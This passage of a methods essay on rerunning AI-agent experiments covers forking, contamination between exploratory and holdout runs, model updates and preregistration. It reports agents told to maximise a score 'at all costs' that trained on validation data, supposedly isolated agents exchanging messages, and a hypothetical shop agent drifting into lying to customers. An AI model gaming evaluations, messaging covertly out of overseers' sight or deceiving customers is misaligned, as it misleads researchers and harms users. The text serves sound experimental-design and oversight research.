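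Forks are also good for exploration, because researchers can choose where to look. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) tested customer-service agents for airlines, shops and phone companies. A language model picked a promising moment in a finished conversation, and the conversation restarted from there with a different reply from the simulated customer. For each task, 8 complete conversations and 4 forks exposed 16.2 failures per 100,000 of the agent's tokens, compared with 13.6 for 12 complete conversations. The higher figure shows that forks find failures efficiently, but it doesn't estimate how often agents fail with ordinary customers, because the method picks replies that are as unlike the original as possible, so the forks are not a random sample of conversations.

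### When is a fork valid?

A fork is valid if the restored copy behaves as the original would have done. Li and colleagues give a formal condition for the environment. Let *s* be its state, σ the operation that saves it and ρ the operation that restores it. The environment is forkable for *h* steps if, for any fixed sequence of *h* actions,

P(τ | start from ρ(σ(*s*)), *a*₁, …, *a*ₕ) = P(τ | start from *s*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₕ)

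where τ is the sequence of states that follows. The two sides have to agree in their probabilities, so a shop with random customers can meet the condition even though no two continuations match. If the environment has no randomness, the condition requires identical states.

The agent's context and memory must also come from the same moment as the environment, or the agent may remember ordering stock that the restored shop never received. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forks coding agents and saves only between turns, because in the middle of a turn the agent has already committed to several tool calls and no context matches the half-changed environment. The model must stay the same too, which experimenters can't control if its provider updates or withdraws it.

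Snapshots usually leave something out. Akewar and Ranjan save the agent's workspace files, the transcript and the facts the agent has discovered, but not running programs or open tool sessions. Liu and colleagues save the whole disk, including any software the agent installed outside its workspace, but not the computer's working memory, which would take too much storage to save at every step. They forbid the agent to leave programs running in the background so that nothing important is in working memory between turns. Nakash and colleagues include the state of the simulated customer and the original random seed. To get several different futures from such a snapshot, researchers have to replace the seed, or the forks will repeat some of the same random draws.

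The shop might keep a delivery timer in a running program, or use a payment login that expires. If payments fail after a restore, the agent may start making excuses to customers, and researchers could mistake the effect of the bad restore for drift. They can check for this by restoring some snapshots without changing anything and comparing the continuations with runs that were never interrupted. Researchers can't restore the outside world, so they can't fully fork an agent that deals with real customers or live websites.

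Saving and restoring take little time. In Akewar and Ranjan's experiment, saving took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring took 9.7, though the slowest 5% of restores took more than 20 seconds. The average snapshot was 14 megabytes. At those rates, saving the shop after every one of its 200 sessions would add about 15 minutes and 2.8 gigabytes to each run. These figures come from 12 short programming tasks, and an agent with a larger environment would need more time and storage.

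### Bacteria restarted from the freezer

Biologists have performed the same operations on living things. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor. His laboratory grew them in a medium with a little glucose and froze a sample of each every 500 generations. The medium also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. None of the populations could use it for more than 30,000 generations, but by about generation 31,500 one of them could.

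That single event had two possible explanations. The bacteria might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any population. Or this population might have picked up earlier mutations that made the change possible. If the first explanation was right, bacteria from every stage of the population's history should have the same small chance of making the change, whereas under the second, bacteria from later stages should have a better chance.

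Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski published a test of these predictions in 2008. They thawed the ancestor and bacteria from many later points in the population's history, and grew new populations from them in three experiments:

| Experiment | New populations | Populations that evolved citrate use |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 4 |
| Second | 340 | 5 |
| Third | 2,800 | 8 |

All 17 successes came from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later. Blount and colleagues concluded that by then at least one mutation had made success more likely.

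In the terms used for agents, the populations grown from the ancestor were restarts and those grown from later samples were forks. The experiment is a good model for a drift study because the hypothesis came from one population and was tested on new ones. It also shows that reproducing a rare outcome can take many runs, since only about 0.5% of the 3,212 new populations evolved the trait. The bacterial forks were incomplete too, because each new population grew from a single type of cell from the frozen sample, without the other types that had lived alongside it.

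Lenski's other 11 populations started from the same ancestor under the same conditions, but by 2008 none had evolved the ability to use citrate. The forks showed that one population's later history made the trait more likely, but gave no reason to expect the same history in the other populations.

### New deployments

Each time the researchers restart the shop, its products, owner and simulated customers stay the same, so drift that depends on an odd feature of that shop will appear in every batch. A new deployment puts the agent in a different setting, such as a hotel with its own guests and staff, and lets it build up its memory there. If the agent becomes less honest in the hotel too, the shop alone can't explain the change.

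This kind of rerun takes the most human effort. Nakash and colleagues note that each new task for a customer-service agent needs its own consistent set of tools, policies, database entries and customer story, plus a rule for judging success. Developers of such benchmarks therefore tend to repeat the same tasks many times. Researchers could instead study an agent already deployed at several companies, but the companies' circumstances differ, and, as in studies of human cohorts, the researchers can't control those differences or start again.

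### How cheap are reruns?

Token counts give a rough idea of what a long run costs. Liu and colleagues tested several models on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. Attempting every task once took 352 million tokens with GPT-5.6 Luna (about 3 million per attempt) and 1.87 billion with Claude Sonnet 5 (about 17 million per attempt). The totals are high mainly because an agent rereads much of its context at every step. A Vending-Bench run takes more than 20 million tokens.

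If a run of the invented shop also took 20 million tokens, 20 exploratory and 20 holdout runs would use 800 million. They would cost $800 at an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, and $4,000 at $5. The model judge would add to this because it also has to read the transcripts. Many research groups could afford the total. Liu and colleagues used 7.5 billion tokens, more than nine times as many, to give Claude Sonnet 5 four attempts at each task. The researchers could also do all 20 holdout runs at once, whereas a second human cohort takes as long as the first.

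Forks can use less compute than restarts because they reuse the beginning of a run. Ten forks from session 100 of the shop require 1,000 new sessions, compared with 2,000 for ten restarts. Published savings vary. In Akewar and Ranjan's experiment, an agent that restarted a task used about 641,000 tokens on average, while one that resumed after the first step used about 163,000. Adding a snapshot one step later saved no measurable additional time, because a resumed agent works its way forward again and may not follow the original route. In the airline tests by Nakash and colleagues, two complete conversations and two forks per task used only 8% fewer tokens than four complete conversations. When Liu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, forking used about half as many tokens as four full attempts. However, they forked only failed attempts and stopped as soon as one fork succeeded, so the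 snapshots account for only part of the saving.

Forking can also take more computing time than it is worth. Li and colleagues trained a coding agent with forks and compared it with one trained the ordinary way for the same amount of computing time. The agent trained with forks solved 36.2% of the test problems, and the other solved 33.4%. When they quadrupled the computing time needed for saving, restoring and rerunning, the figure with forks fell to 33.2%. They tried each setting only once, so the exact point at which forking stops helping is uncertain.

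If each run takes weeks on an expensive model, the shop researchers may be able to afford only one batch. They would then have to split that batch between exploration and confirmation, as they would with people, and lose power in the way Fafchamps and Labonne describe.

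## How can the exploratory stage contaminate the holdout runs?

Holdout runs can still depend on the exploratory runs even when the agent is restarted with fresh seeds. The two batches may share a leftover file, an account, or a researcher who has read the first batch and is still adjusting the second. Many hypotheses reach the holdout stage partly because of chance differences in the exploratory runs, so anything that carries those differences into the holdout runs will tend to confirm the hypotheses.

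Suppose memory has no effect on the invented shop agent's honesty, but honesty happened to fall by 1.2 standard deviations in the exploratory runs. If half of that difference carries over to the holdout runs, the expected difference there is 0.6 standard deviations instead of zero. With 10 runs per arm and a significance threshold of 0.05/3, the chance of a false finding rises from 1.7% to about 12%.

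### Memory and files left by earlier runs

If researchers don't delete an agent's notes between runs, the next run starts with them. Suppose an exploratory shop agent saved the note "customers rarely check delivery dates" and the file is still there when the holdout runs begin. An agent with memory on can read the note in all 200 sessions, while an agent in the other arm can read it only in session 1, because the researchers wipe its memory afterwards. The note therefore mainly affects the arm with memory on, and it could reproduce the drop in honesty there even if no new agent would write such a note.

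Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, reports that state carried over between runs within each arm of a pilot study of an agent that looks for security weaknesses in web applications. The pilot had five arms of three runs each, and the second and third runs in an arm were not independent of the first. In the preregistered follow-up, every run had a fresh container, an isolated copy of the application under test, and no memory or configuration from earlier runs. Moutesidis also mixed the 20 runs of the two arms in a random order fixed before the first run, so that anything that did build up over time would affect both arms about equally.

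Researchers can't rely on a setting that is supposed to turn memory off. Moutesidis found that one such switch stopped the memory system from saving anything new, but two other routes still fetched the history of earlier runs from storage, so an arm labelled "memory off" had received the full history. The same fault in the shop would turn the wiped arm into a second memory-on arm. Even in the follow-up study, a leftover scratchpad file briefly caused a write to go to the wrong run, and Moutesidis lists isolating these files as unfinished work.

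The shop researchers should therefore check what the agent can read. Before each holdout run, they can list every file, database record and memory entry available to it and compare the list with one from a clean installation. After the last exploratory run, they can also write the name of an invented supplier into every folder, memory store and account that the exploratory runs used, and then reset everything. If a holdout agent mentions that supplier, something survived the reset.

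### Shared accounts, websites and message channels

Resetting the agent's machine doesn't remove information stored elsewhere. Suppose the shop agents in both stages order from a simulated supplier through the same account. If the exploratory agents paid late, the supplier's software may demand payment in advance from the holdout agents, which then run short of cash and refuse refunds. The researchers would then see the refund hypothesis confirmed because of the bad credit record the exploratory agents left behind.

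Agents with web access may also find material about the experiment itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues describe a similar problem in which agents searching the web to answer test questions sometimes find a page with both the question and its answer, and can copy the answer instead of working it out. If the shop researchers posted their exploratory transcripts online, a holdout agent might find them and learn which changes the researchers expect.

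Simultaneous runs can influence one another directly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages.

Conversation with other agents may change more than an agent's views on the topic discussed. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave eight copies of one model private briefings and let them discuss a budget for 30 rounds. The copies answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after the discussion. In one scenario, their answers shifted by an average of 1.68 points, summed over five traits, compared with 0.76 for copies that had the same briefings but no discussion. Copies that spent the same number of steps reasoning alone shifted by 1.45, and the difference of 0.23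 between them and the discussion group was not statistically significant. Much of the change may therefore come from long activity of any kind, and the separate effect of messages is uncertain.

The researchers can close these channels by giving every run its own accounts and allowing connections only to an approved list of addresses. If the agent needs a website, a recorded copy is safer than the live one. After the runs, the researchers can search the network logs for any address that two runs could both write to, since agents could use it to pass messages.

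### Prompts, tasks and judges tuned on exploratory transcripts

Researchers may use transcripts from the exploratory runs to improve a prompt, a task or a model judge. If they finish these changes before the first holdout run, the holdout test keeps its error rate, because the changes, like the choice of hypothesis, depend only on the exploratory runs. The changes can still alter what the score measures.

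Suppose the shop researchers adjust the honesty judge until it flags a dozen exploratory transcripts that they consider dishonest. Most of these transcripts come from the memory-on arm, where agents often write things like "as I noted last week". The tuned judge may treat such phrases as signs of dishonesty. Agents with memory will use them in new runs too, so the holdout scores will differ between the arms even if honesty doesn't. New runs can't expose this error, because the judge makes it in both stages.

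The pilot by Moutesidis had a scoring system of this kind. Its rules were written after the runs and formed a keyword classifier tuned to the exact titles of the security findings in those 15 runs. It marked a finding as false if the title didn't match any of the rules. In 7 of the 15 runs, it rejected a finding that another part of the system had accepted as real under the same title. For the follow-up, Moutesidis had a new session of a language model do the scoring with a fixed guide, and removed the arm labels from the records. The judge still came from the same model family as the agent, and there is no record of its exact version.

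A prompt can also reveal the purpose of a study. In one arm of the pilot, the agent read in its prompt that it was reproducing "a controlled arm" of an experiment, which alone might have changed its behaviour. The follow-up prompts didn't mention an experiment, and at any given time the two arms' prompts differed in only one configuration sentence. Moutesidis acknowledges that the agent could still have worked out its condition from that sentence.

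If researchers rewrite the tasks, they change the situation the result describes. The shop researchers might notice that agents lie mostly about delivery dates, then have every simulated customer ask about them. Both arms would face the same customers, so the comparison would be fair, but the size of the effect would apply only to a shop where every customer asks about delivery dates.

The researchers can test a tuned judge by comparing its grades with those of human raters on transcripts from a few extra runs not used for tuning. They can also insert "as I noted last week" into honest transcripts and see whether the honesty scores fall. They should then keep the judge, prompts and tasks unchanged until they have scored the last holdout run.

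### Model updates behind a stable name

Many experimenters access a model on its provider's servers by name, and the provider can change the model or the software around it without changing the name. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed substantially over several months. According to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), the changes affected their accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour.

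More recent monitoring suggests that changes are common. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) for more than four months. They detected 9 likely changes on 14 endpoints at the provider Fireworks, or 2.2 per endpoint per year, and 11 on 71 endpoints at Chutes, or 0.8 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random times, a three-month study using one endpoint has a 42% chance of encountering at least one change at the Fireworks rate and an 18% chance at the Chutes rate. Many of these changes may be harmless, since the method can detect a single step of further training and also reacts to new hardware.

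Other changes clearly affect users. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic that made Claude's responses worse in 2025. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went undetected for weeks.

If a model update happens between the shop study's two stages, both holdout arms use the new model, so comparing them is still fair. But if the drift doesn't reappear, the researchers can't tell whether the original finding was a fluke or the new model doesn't drift. An update during the holdout stage is worse if the researchers complete one arm before starting the other, because they could mistake a difference between the two models for an effect of memory. Alternating runs from the two arms largely prevents this.

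Zheng and colleagues repeated the budget discussions with five more models, including DeepSeek-V3. Their records list this model as "deepseek-chat" in the runs with discussion and "deepseek-v4-flash" in the runs without it. Nobody recorded the exact revisions, so the difference between the two DeepSeek arms may reflect a change of model. Zheng and colleagues disclose the mismatch and don't claim that the revisions were the same.

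The main results are unaffected because they come from a Qwen model on the team's own server. But the DeepSeek runs did contribute to a claim about the five additional models, all of which shifted more on average with discussion. If discussion had no effect, the probability of all five shifting more with it would be 1/2⁵, or 3.1%. Without DeepSeek, the probability for the remaining four is 1/2⁴, or 6.3%. A later, larger comparison with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found a clear effect in both scenarios, but it used a rolling model name, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time.

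Researchers can check for updates cheaply. In the test by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, the experimenter sends the model the single letter "x" several times, asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities that the model gives to the likeliest tokens. Later the experimenter does the same again and calculates

*S* = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability now|

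Log probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the experimenter shuffles all the replies into two random groups many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a value at least as large as *S*. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending the letter once an hour would cost about $0.14 a year.

The 2026 method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only a model's replies. This matters because only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. The method looks for prompts where the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability. It sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different replies. These near-ties make exact replay difficult, but they help detect drift because even a tiny change in the model can break them. On most commercial endpoints, the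 search took fewer than 1,500 requests.

The shop researchers could apply either check before and after each holdout run and save the most exact version name the provider reports. They would need a strict threshold because they would make 40 checks. With an open model, they can simply keep a copy of the model and its software.

### Selective retries and exclusions

A run of 200 sessions can fail because of a server error or a broken payment tool, and researchers then have to decide whether to repeat it. If they decide after seeing the scores, they can create a false effect. Suppose they did every memory-on holdout run twice and kept the one with the lower honesty score. With normally distributed scores, the memory-on average would fall by 0.56 standard deviations even if memory had no effect.

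Exclusions can also hide real drift. A shop agent that lies to its customers may lose them, run out of money and close the shop in session 150. If the researchers exclude every run that ends early, they will remove the worst cases of drift from the memory-on arm.

Moutesidis wrote an exclusion rule before the first run of the follow-up. A run could be excluded only for specific infrastructure failures at the start, and another run from the same arm would replace it at the end of the schedule. None of the 20 runs qualified for exclusion. The pilot's handling of missing data was less careful. Its report said that no agent had contacted a forbidden test address in any of 15 runs, although this was measured in only 14 of them.

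For the additional models, Zheng and colleagues used the last complete attempt at each planned run and kept all complete attempts on record. They also kept results that went against their hypothesis. But under their rule, researchers who dislike a result could replace it by running another attempt. Nothing suggests that Zheng and colleagues did so, but using the first complete attempt would prevent this.

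The shop researchers should log every run they start, along with its arm and why it ended. Someone who can't see the value scores should apply the exclusion rule. If one arm loses many more runs than the other, the memory condition may have caused the losses.

### Analysts who see early holdout results

The holdout runs can also contaminate the choice of hypothesis. Suppose the shop's 40 scores are independent and none of them drifts. Halfway through the holdout stage, a researcher looks at the results, switches to the score with the largest difference so far, and tests it on all the holdout runs at the 5% level. She would report a false finding in more than a third of such studies, because she chose the score using half of the data she tests it on.

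She might do something less obvious, such as correcting an error in the judge's instructions only when the early results disappoint her. An AI research assistant can do the same. If it has persistent memory, it may also save what it saw in a holdout transcript and use it weeks later when someone asks it to finish the analysis.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested how AI research agents behave when they can see data meant for evaluation. Their agents trained machine-learning models and tried to improve the models' scores on a validation set. When the agents saw only each model's score, their results held up well on a separate set they never saw. Bertran and colleagues then gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than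 the result on the unseen data. Many of the agents had trained their models on the validation examples.

This figure shows why an instruction not to look is poor protection, although the conditions were deliberately extreme, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary AI analyst would misuse data. The shop researchers can store the holdout results where neither people nor AI assistants can open them until the last run ends. During the runs, an automatic monitor can report crashes and costs without revealing value scores.

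### A short message between the stages

Bertran and colleagues also devised output compression, a procedure that limits what one stage can pass to the next. An explorer agent with access to validation scores searches for a good way to train a model. A compressor agent reads the explorer's full record and writes a message with a length limit, such as 32 tokens. A fresh reproducer agent then follows the message's instructions to train its own model. It receives the training data, but not the explorer's code or record, the validation data or any validation score.

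The software around the agents enforced this separation by keeping the reproducer in its own directory, with no validation files, and cutting off any message that was too long. At 38 of 41 checkpoints across 8 datasets, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, with messages of at most 32 tokens. Gains that explorers had made by exploiting the validation data did not carry over. Reproducers with 128-token messages fell short by more than 5% at all 38 of the overfitted checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

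The method rests on a mathematical limit. If a message has at most *B* tokens from a vocabulary of size |*V*|, there are only so many models that the reproducer could produce. For an error rate between 0 and 1, measured on *n* validation examples, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ

|measured error − true error| ≤ √(((*B* + 1) ln|*V*| + ln(2/δ)) / 2*n*)

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 6 percentage points for 50,000 examples and 20 points for 5,000. Bertran and colleagues call the bound loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. It also applies only to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. If the shop's 20 exploratory runs replaced the examples, the limit would exceed 100 points and be meaningless.

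Keeping the message short also doesn't prevent researchers from carrying forward a false lead. With 40 scores and two possible directions for each, there are 80 simple hypotheses, and naming one takes only log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits. "Honesty falls with memory on" is just as short if it is false. So the shop study still needs new runs to guard against chance findings.

One AI analyst could read the exploratory transcripts and write a message that names only the score, the direction and the sessions to compare. A second analyst, with no access to those transcripts, could use the message to write the test and later apply it to the holdout runs. This separation would keep the second analyst from fitting the test to odd phrases or events in the exploratory runs.

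Bertran and colleagues also gave some reproducers a blank message. On six datasets, these reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, and none came close to the explorer's later results. The shop researchers could test for leaks the same way. If analysts given a blank message keep proposing the three exploratory leads, they may have found the exploratory results some other way, or they may be making an obvious guess. The researchers would need to inspect the analysts' files to find out which.

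A model may have learned about the data during its training, and limiting messages can't prevent that. Bertran and colleagues found no sign of this but couldn't rule it out. In the shop study, this could happen if the researchers published their exploratory transcripts and then used a newer model for the holdout runs.

### An isolation checklist

The shop researchers could go through the following list. The decisions in the second column belong in the frozen plan.

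| Possible link | Before the holdout runs | During and after the holdout runs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and files | Reset all storage and compare it with a clean installation | Search the transcripts for the planted marker |
| Accounts and networks | Create new accounts for each run and restrict outside connections | Search the logs for places where two runs could both write |
| Prompts, tasks and judges | Finish all tuning and test the judge on separate transcripts | Use the same versions for every run and hide the arm labels |
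| Model updates | Record the exact version and take baseline readings | Alternate the arms at random and repeat the readings |
| Retries and exclusions | State which failures count and which attempt to use | Log every run started and compare losses between the arms |
| Analysts | Remove access to the holdout results | Open the results only after the last run |

### A test for leftover dependence

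Researchers may still miss a link after these checks, so they can also test whether holdout runs resemble the particular exploratory runs that came before them in the same place.

Suppose each exploratory run used its own slot, meaning a particular machine, storage area and set of network connections. The researchers assign the 10 holdout runs in each arm at random to the slots that the same arm used before, which produces 20 pairs. For each pair they calculate

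*d* = average over the 40 scores of |exploratory score − holdout score|

after putting all the scores on a common scale. Let *T* be the average of *d* over the 20 pairs. If nothing passed through the slots, a holdout run should be no more similar to its slot's previous occupant than to any other exploratory run in that arm. The researchers shuffle the pairs within each arm, for example 9,999 times, and recalculate *T* each time. The p-value is

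*p* = (1 + number of shuffles with *T* as small as the real one or smaller) / 10,000

A small p-value means the paired runs are more alike than chance would explain. The cause may be a leftover file, or just a slow machine that affects every run on it.

With 20 pairs, the test will probably miss weak links, so a large p-value doesn't prove independence. It also can't detect a leak that reaches every holdout run equally, such as an old note that all the agents can read. To look for such a leak, researchers can compare session 1 of the holdout runs with session 1 of a few extra runs on newly installed machines. No agent should have memories at that point, so a consistent difference would suggest that the holdout runs did not start clean, or that the model had changed.

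If either comparison reveals a link, the researchers should find and remove it, treat the affected batch as exploratory, and carry out new holdout runs.

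## What must be fixed before the holdout runs start?

Researchers who can always run another holdout batch can keep going until one gives the result they want. They therefore need to fix the hypotheses, agent, measures, test, number of runs and stopping rule before the first holdout run. They also need records that let others check whether they kept to the plan.

### Repeated attempts and repeated looks

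Suppose memory has no effect on the invented shop agent, and each holdout batch has a 5% chance of a false finding. If the researchers run five separate batches, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. After 14 batches it passes 50%. At $1 per million tokens, a batch of 20 runs costs $400, so five batches cost $2,000. The researchers may not think they are cheating, because they can usually find an excuse for a failed batch, such as a slow payment tool or a badly worded prompt.

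Researchers can also raise the error rate within a single batch by testing the results as runs come in and stopping as soon as the difference is significant, a practice called optional stopping. If they test at the 5% level after each fifth of the runs, they have about a 14% chance of a false finding. With ten equally spaced tests the chance is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the number of runs and tests grows without limit. These figures assume normally distributed scores with a known spread. Testing one batch five times raises the error rate less than testing five new batches, because each test includes the data from the one before. Researchers who want five tests can plan them in advance and use a threshold of about 0.016 at each, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%.

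### The choices in an agent experiment

Besides the number of attempts, researchers can vary the experiment itself. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices that researchers might adjust until they get the result they expect, including the model, its settings and memory, the wording of prompts, the treatment of refusals, the statistical test and which pilot studies to mention. In Vaccaro's view, agent experiments are both cheap to run and highly flexible. Experiments with human subjects involve many similar choices, but recruiting people costs enough to discourage researchers from trying every combination. Machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and standard measures leave less to adjust.

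Vaccaro used anchoring, the tendency of numerical estimates to move towards a recently seen number, to demonstrate the problem. The simulation combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of one experiment. The anchoring index was negative in some versions, near zero in others and above 1 in others, while people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher could therefore report that language models are anchored as people are, that they are not anchored, or that they move away from the anchor.

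Part of this range may reflect real differences in anchoring between models and questions. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about anchoring. But the simulation shows why agreement between a few models can be weak evidence. There are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, and a researcher can report only the best three and present them as a test of robustness.

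The shop researchers have similar freedom even after the runs end. With two versions of the judge's prompt, three definitions of the "closing sessions", two exclusion rules and two statistical tests, they could analyse the same holdout runs in 24 ways.

### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for such experiments, in which researchers name the exact model version and settings, copy every prompt word for word, and state the main outcome, the test and the rule for interpreting it. They also state how they will handle refusals and unreadable replies. If a model judge scores the results, they record its version and prompt too. To check whether a finding holds across several prompts or models, they list all of them beforehand and report every result. They also confirm that they have not started collecting data.

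The template includes a history of pilot testing, which covers how many prompts the researchers tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Someone who tried 15 prompts and kept one may have done nothing wrong, but may also have kept it because it produced the expected pattern. An explore-then-confirm study has a long pilot history by design, so researchers have little reason to hide it.

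Researchers who need to adjust a study partway through can use a staged plan, which sets the decision rules for later stages in advance. In Vaccaro's example, if pilot accuracy is below 20%, the researchers add 500 tokens of context, and if it is above 90%, they switch to harder items from a reserve set. The shop researchers could write a similar rule for refunds. If the agents in both arms grant more than 95% of requests in the first four runs, the researchers will simulate more doubtful requests, treat those four runs as exploratory and start again. This rule doesn't depend on the difference between the arms, so the researchers can't use it to select a favourable difference.

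### Does a plan help when another run is cheap?

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) use language models to simulate people in economic experiments. They doubted, in a passage that Vaccaro quotes, that preregistration helps much when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they accept that researchers can easily try prompts until they get the answer they want. They recommend repeating the experiment with many variations of the prompt and publishing all the code so that anyone can inspect and rerun it.

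Horton and colleagues' own work shows how the variations can help. They asked simulated people with different political views how fair it is for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They repeated the question in ten other languages, in ten alternative scenarios and in ten scenarios that a model had written to make the answers change. In every version, the left-leaning agents rated the price rises as no fairer than the right-leaning agents did. Horton and colleagues also treat most such simulations as a way to explore ideas before collecting human data, which requires weaker evidence than a confirmatory test does.

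Vaccaro replies that low cost makes a plan more necessary, because researchers can try more versions without anyone noticing. Public code lets others repeat the final version, but it doesn't show which versions researchers tried first. Vaccaro compares this with meta-analysis, where registration has become widely accepted even though reanalysing published studies costs almost nothing.

Each side is right about a different error. Suppose the shop researchers run five batches and publish the one that succeeded by chance. Repeating the published experiment with fresh seeds will probably expose the mistake, as Horton and colleagues would expect, but it costs $400. Now suppose they tried five prompts for the honesty judge and kept one that treats "as I noted last week" as a sign of dishonesty. The code will reproduce the false result every time, and preregistering the experiment with that judge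 won't prevent the error. A reader who knows about the other four prompts can at least ask for their results, and repeating the analysis with all five would show that the finding depends on the judge.

Critics also object that researchers can game a plan by exploring widely and then registering only the version that worked. Vaccaro answers that the pilot history makes this visible, and that lying about it is riskier when there is a record to check. An explore-then-confirm study allows wide exploration before the plan, but researchers could still cheat by secretly running several holdout batches, registering a plan once one succeeds, and presenting that batch as if it had been run afterwards. With five secret batches, the false-finding rate is again 23%.

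Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register the whole experiment and a list of eligible model families, then run the experiment on the first eligible model released afterwards. Researchers can't have tried the experiment on that model before registering, because it wasn't available yet. In the ten months that Thomas et al. studied, someone who registered on a random day would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next release.

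Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two labelling tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the later day had fewer about half the time. A prompt or setting counted as a "hack" if a model using it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time. Hacks that worked on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In the preregistered part of the study, six of seven hacks failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model.

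The diary result is weaker than it looks because each model judged only 100 pairs of days. A model guessing at random would choose the later day in at least 53 of them 31% of the time. Many of the hacks may have been chance patterns in those 100 pairs, so they might have disappeared on new diaries even with the same model.

In a drift study, switching to a new model makes a failed test ambiguous, just as a model update between the two stages does. The shop researchers should therefore run the main test on the model they explored and list a test on the next model as a separate hypothesis. To show that they didn't run the main test early, they can generate the holdout seeds from a public lottery draw held after they freeze the plan. The seeds may not control the model's own randomness, so they also need to log every run.

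Another criticism, made by Aba Szollosi and colleagues in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), is that writing a plan does little to improve a poor theory. They argued that a statistical test is informative only if the statistical model matches the theory behind it. The criticism is fair. If the shop researchers have no idea why memory should make an agent dishonest, a successful test shows that scores differ but doesn't explain why. But the test keeps its 5% error rate even if the hypothesis is only a hunch, and the researchers can also include a testable explanation in the plan. If they think agents copy cynical notes about customers, they can predict that honesty will recover in forks where they delete those notes.

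Vaccaro cites studies in which preregistered psychology experiments reported smaller effects and more null results than experiments that were not preregistered. Less selective reporting could explain this pattern, but so could differences in who preregisters or which questions they study.

### A time-stamped plan with earlier exposure

*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) compared two ways of training a small tool-using agent in a simulated back office. In one arm, every attempt at the same task met the same simulated faults, and in the other, each attempt met its own set. The study is a useful example of a plan that was frozen after some of the data had been collected, though it isn't about drift.

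Sakib froze the plan on 8 September 2026 and calculated a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Two time-stamping services then signed the hash with the date. This proves that the plan existed by that date, but not that the runs came later. Sakib discloses that one of the 14 runs was a pilot that had already finished, and that its learning curve was known before the plan set the threshold for a secondary measure. Sakib had also seen results on the final test tasks during calibration, in the pilot and in a software check. Sakib wrote in the frozen plan that these tasks had never influenced a decision, but qualifies this claim in the paper, describing them as "not an untouched holdout".

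These disclosures let readers check how much the pilot mattered. The main criterion for training under tool faults required an average gain of at least 0.03 on a learning score and a gain in each of three pairs of runs. The pair that included the pilot gained 0.054, while the others changed by −0.002 and 0.059. The average was 0.037 with the pilot's pair and would have been 0.0285, below the threshold, without it. The criterion failed either way because the score fell in one of the other pairs. A second main criterion, for training with grading errors, failed with an average gain of 0.003.

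Without a plan, Sakib could have presented the final test under tool faults as the main result. In that test, the agents trained with shared faults did better in all three pairs, by 5.1 percentage points on average.

The plan had weaknesses too. Under the plan, a test of recovery from faults passed if the average gain was at least 5 points and every pair improved. The test passed with an average gain of 5.4 points, even though the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.0 to 12.2. The plan also called for measurements on saved versions of the pilot model that no longer existed. Sakib amended the plan before the remaining runs and stated that the pilot's results were already known by then.

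Others have dated their plans without an outside service. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), a study of language models that search a catalogue for the best candidate, compares the timestamps on its plans with a ledger of every call to a model. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) relies on the history of a code repository, in which each prediction comes before its data. Readers can check that such records agree with each other, but researchers can usually set the dates on their own files, which makes those dates easier to fake than the ones in an external registry.

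### A frozen plan for the shop

The invented shop study could use the following plan. The figures are invented too.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses | With memory on, three scores fall more than with memory wiped: honesty with customers, the share of refund requests granted, and the share of large purchases that the agent refers to the owner |
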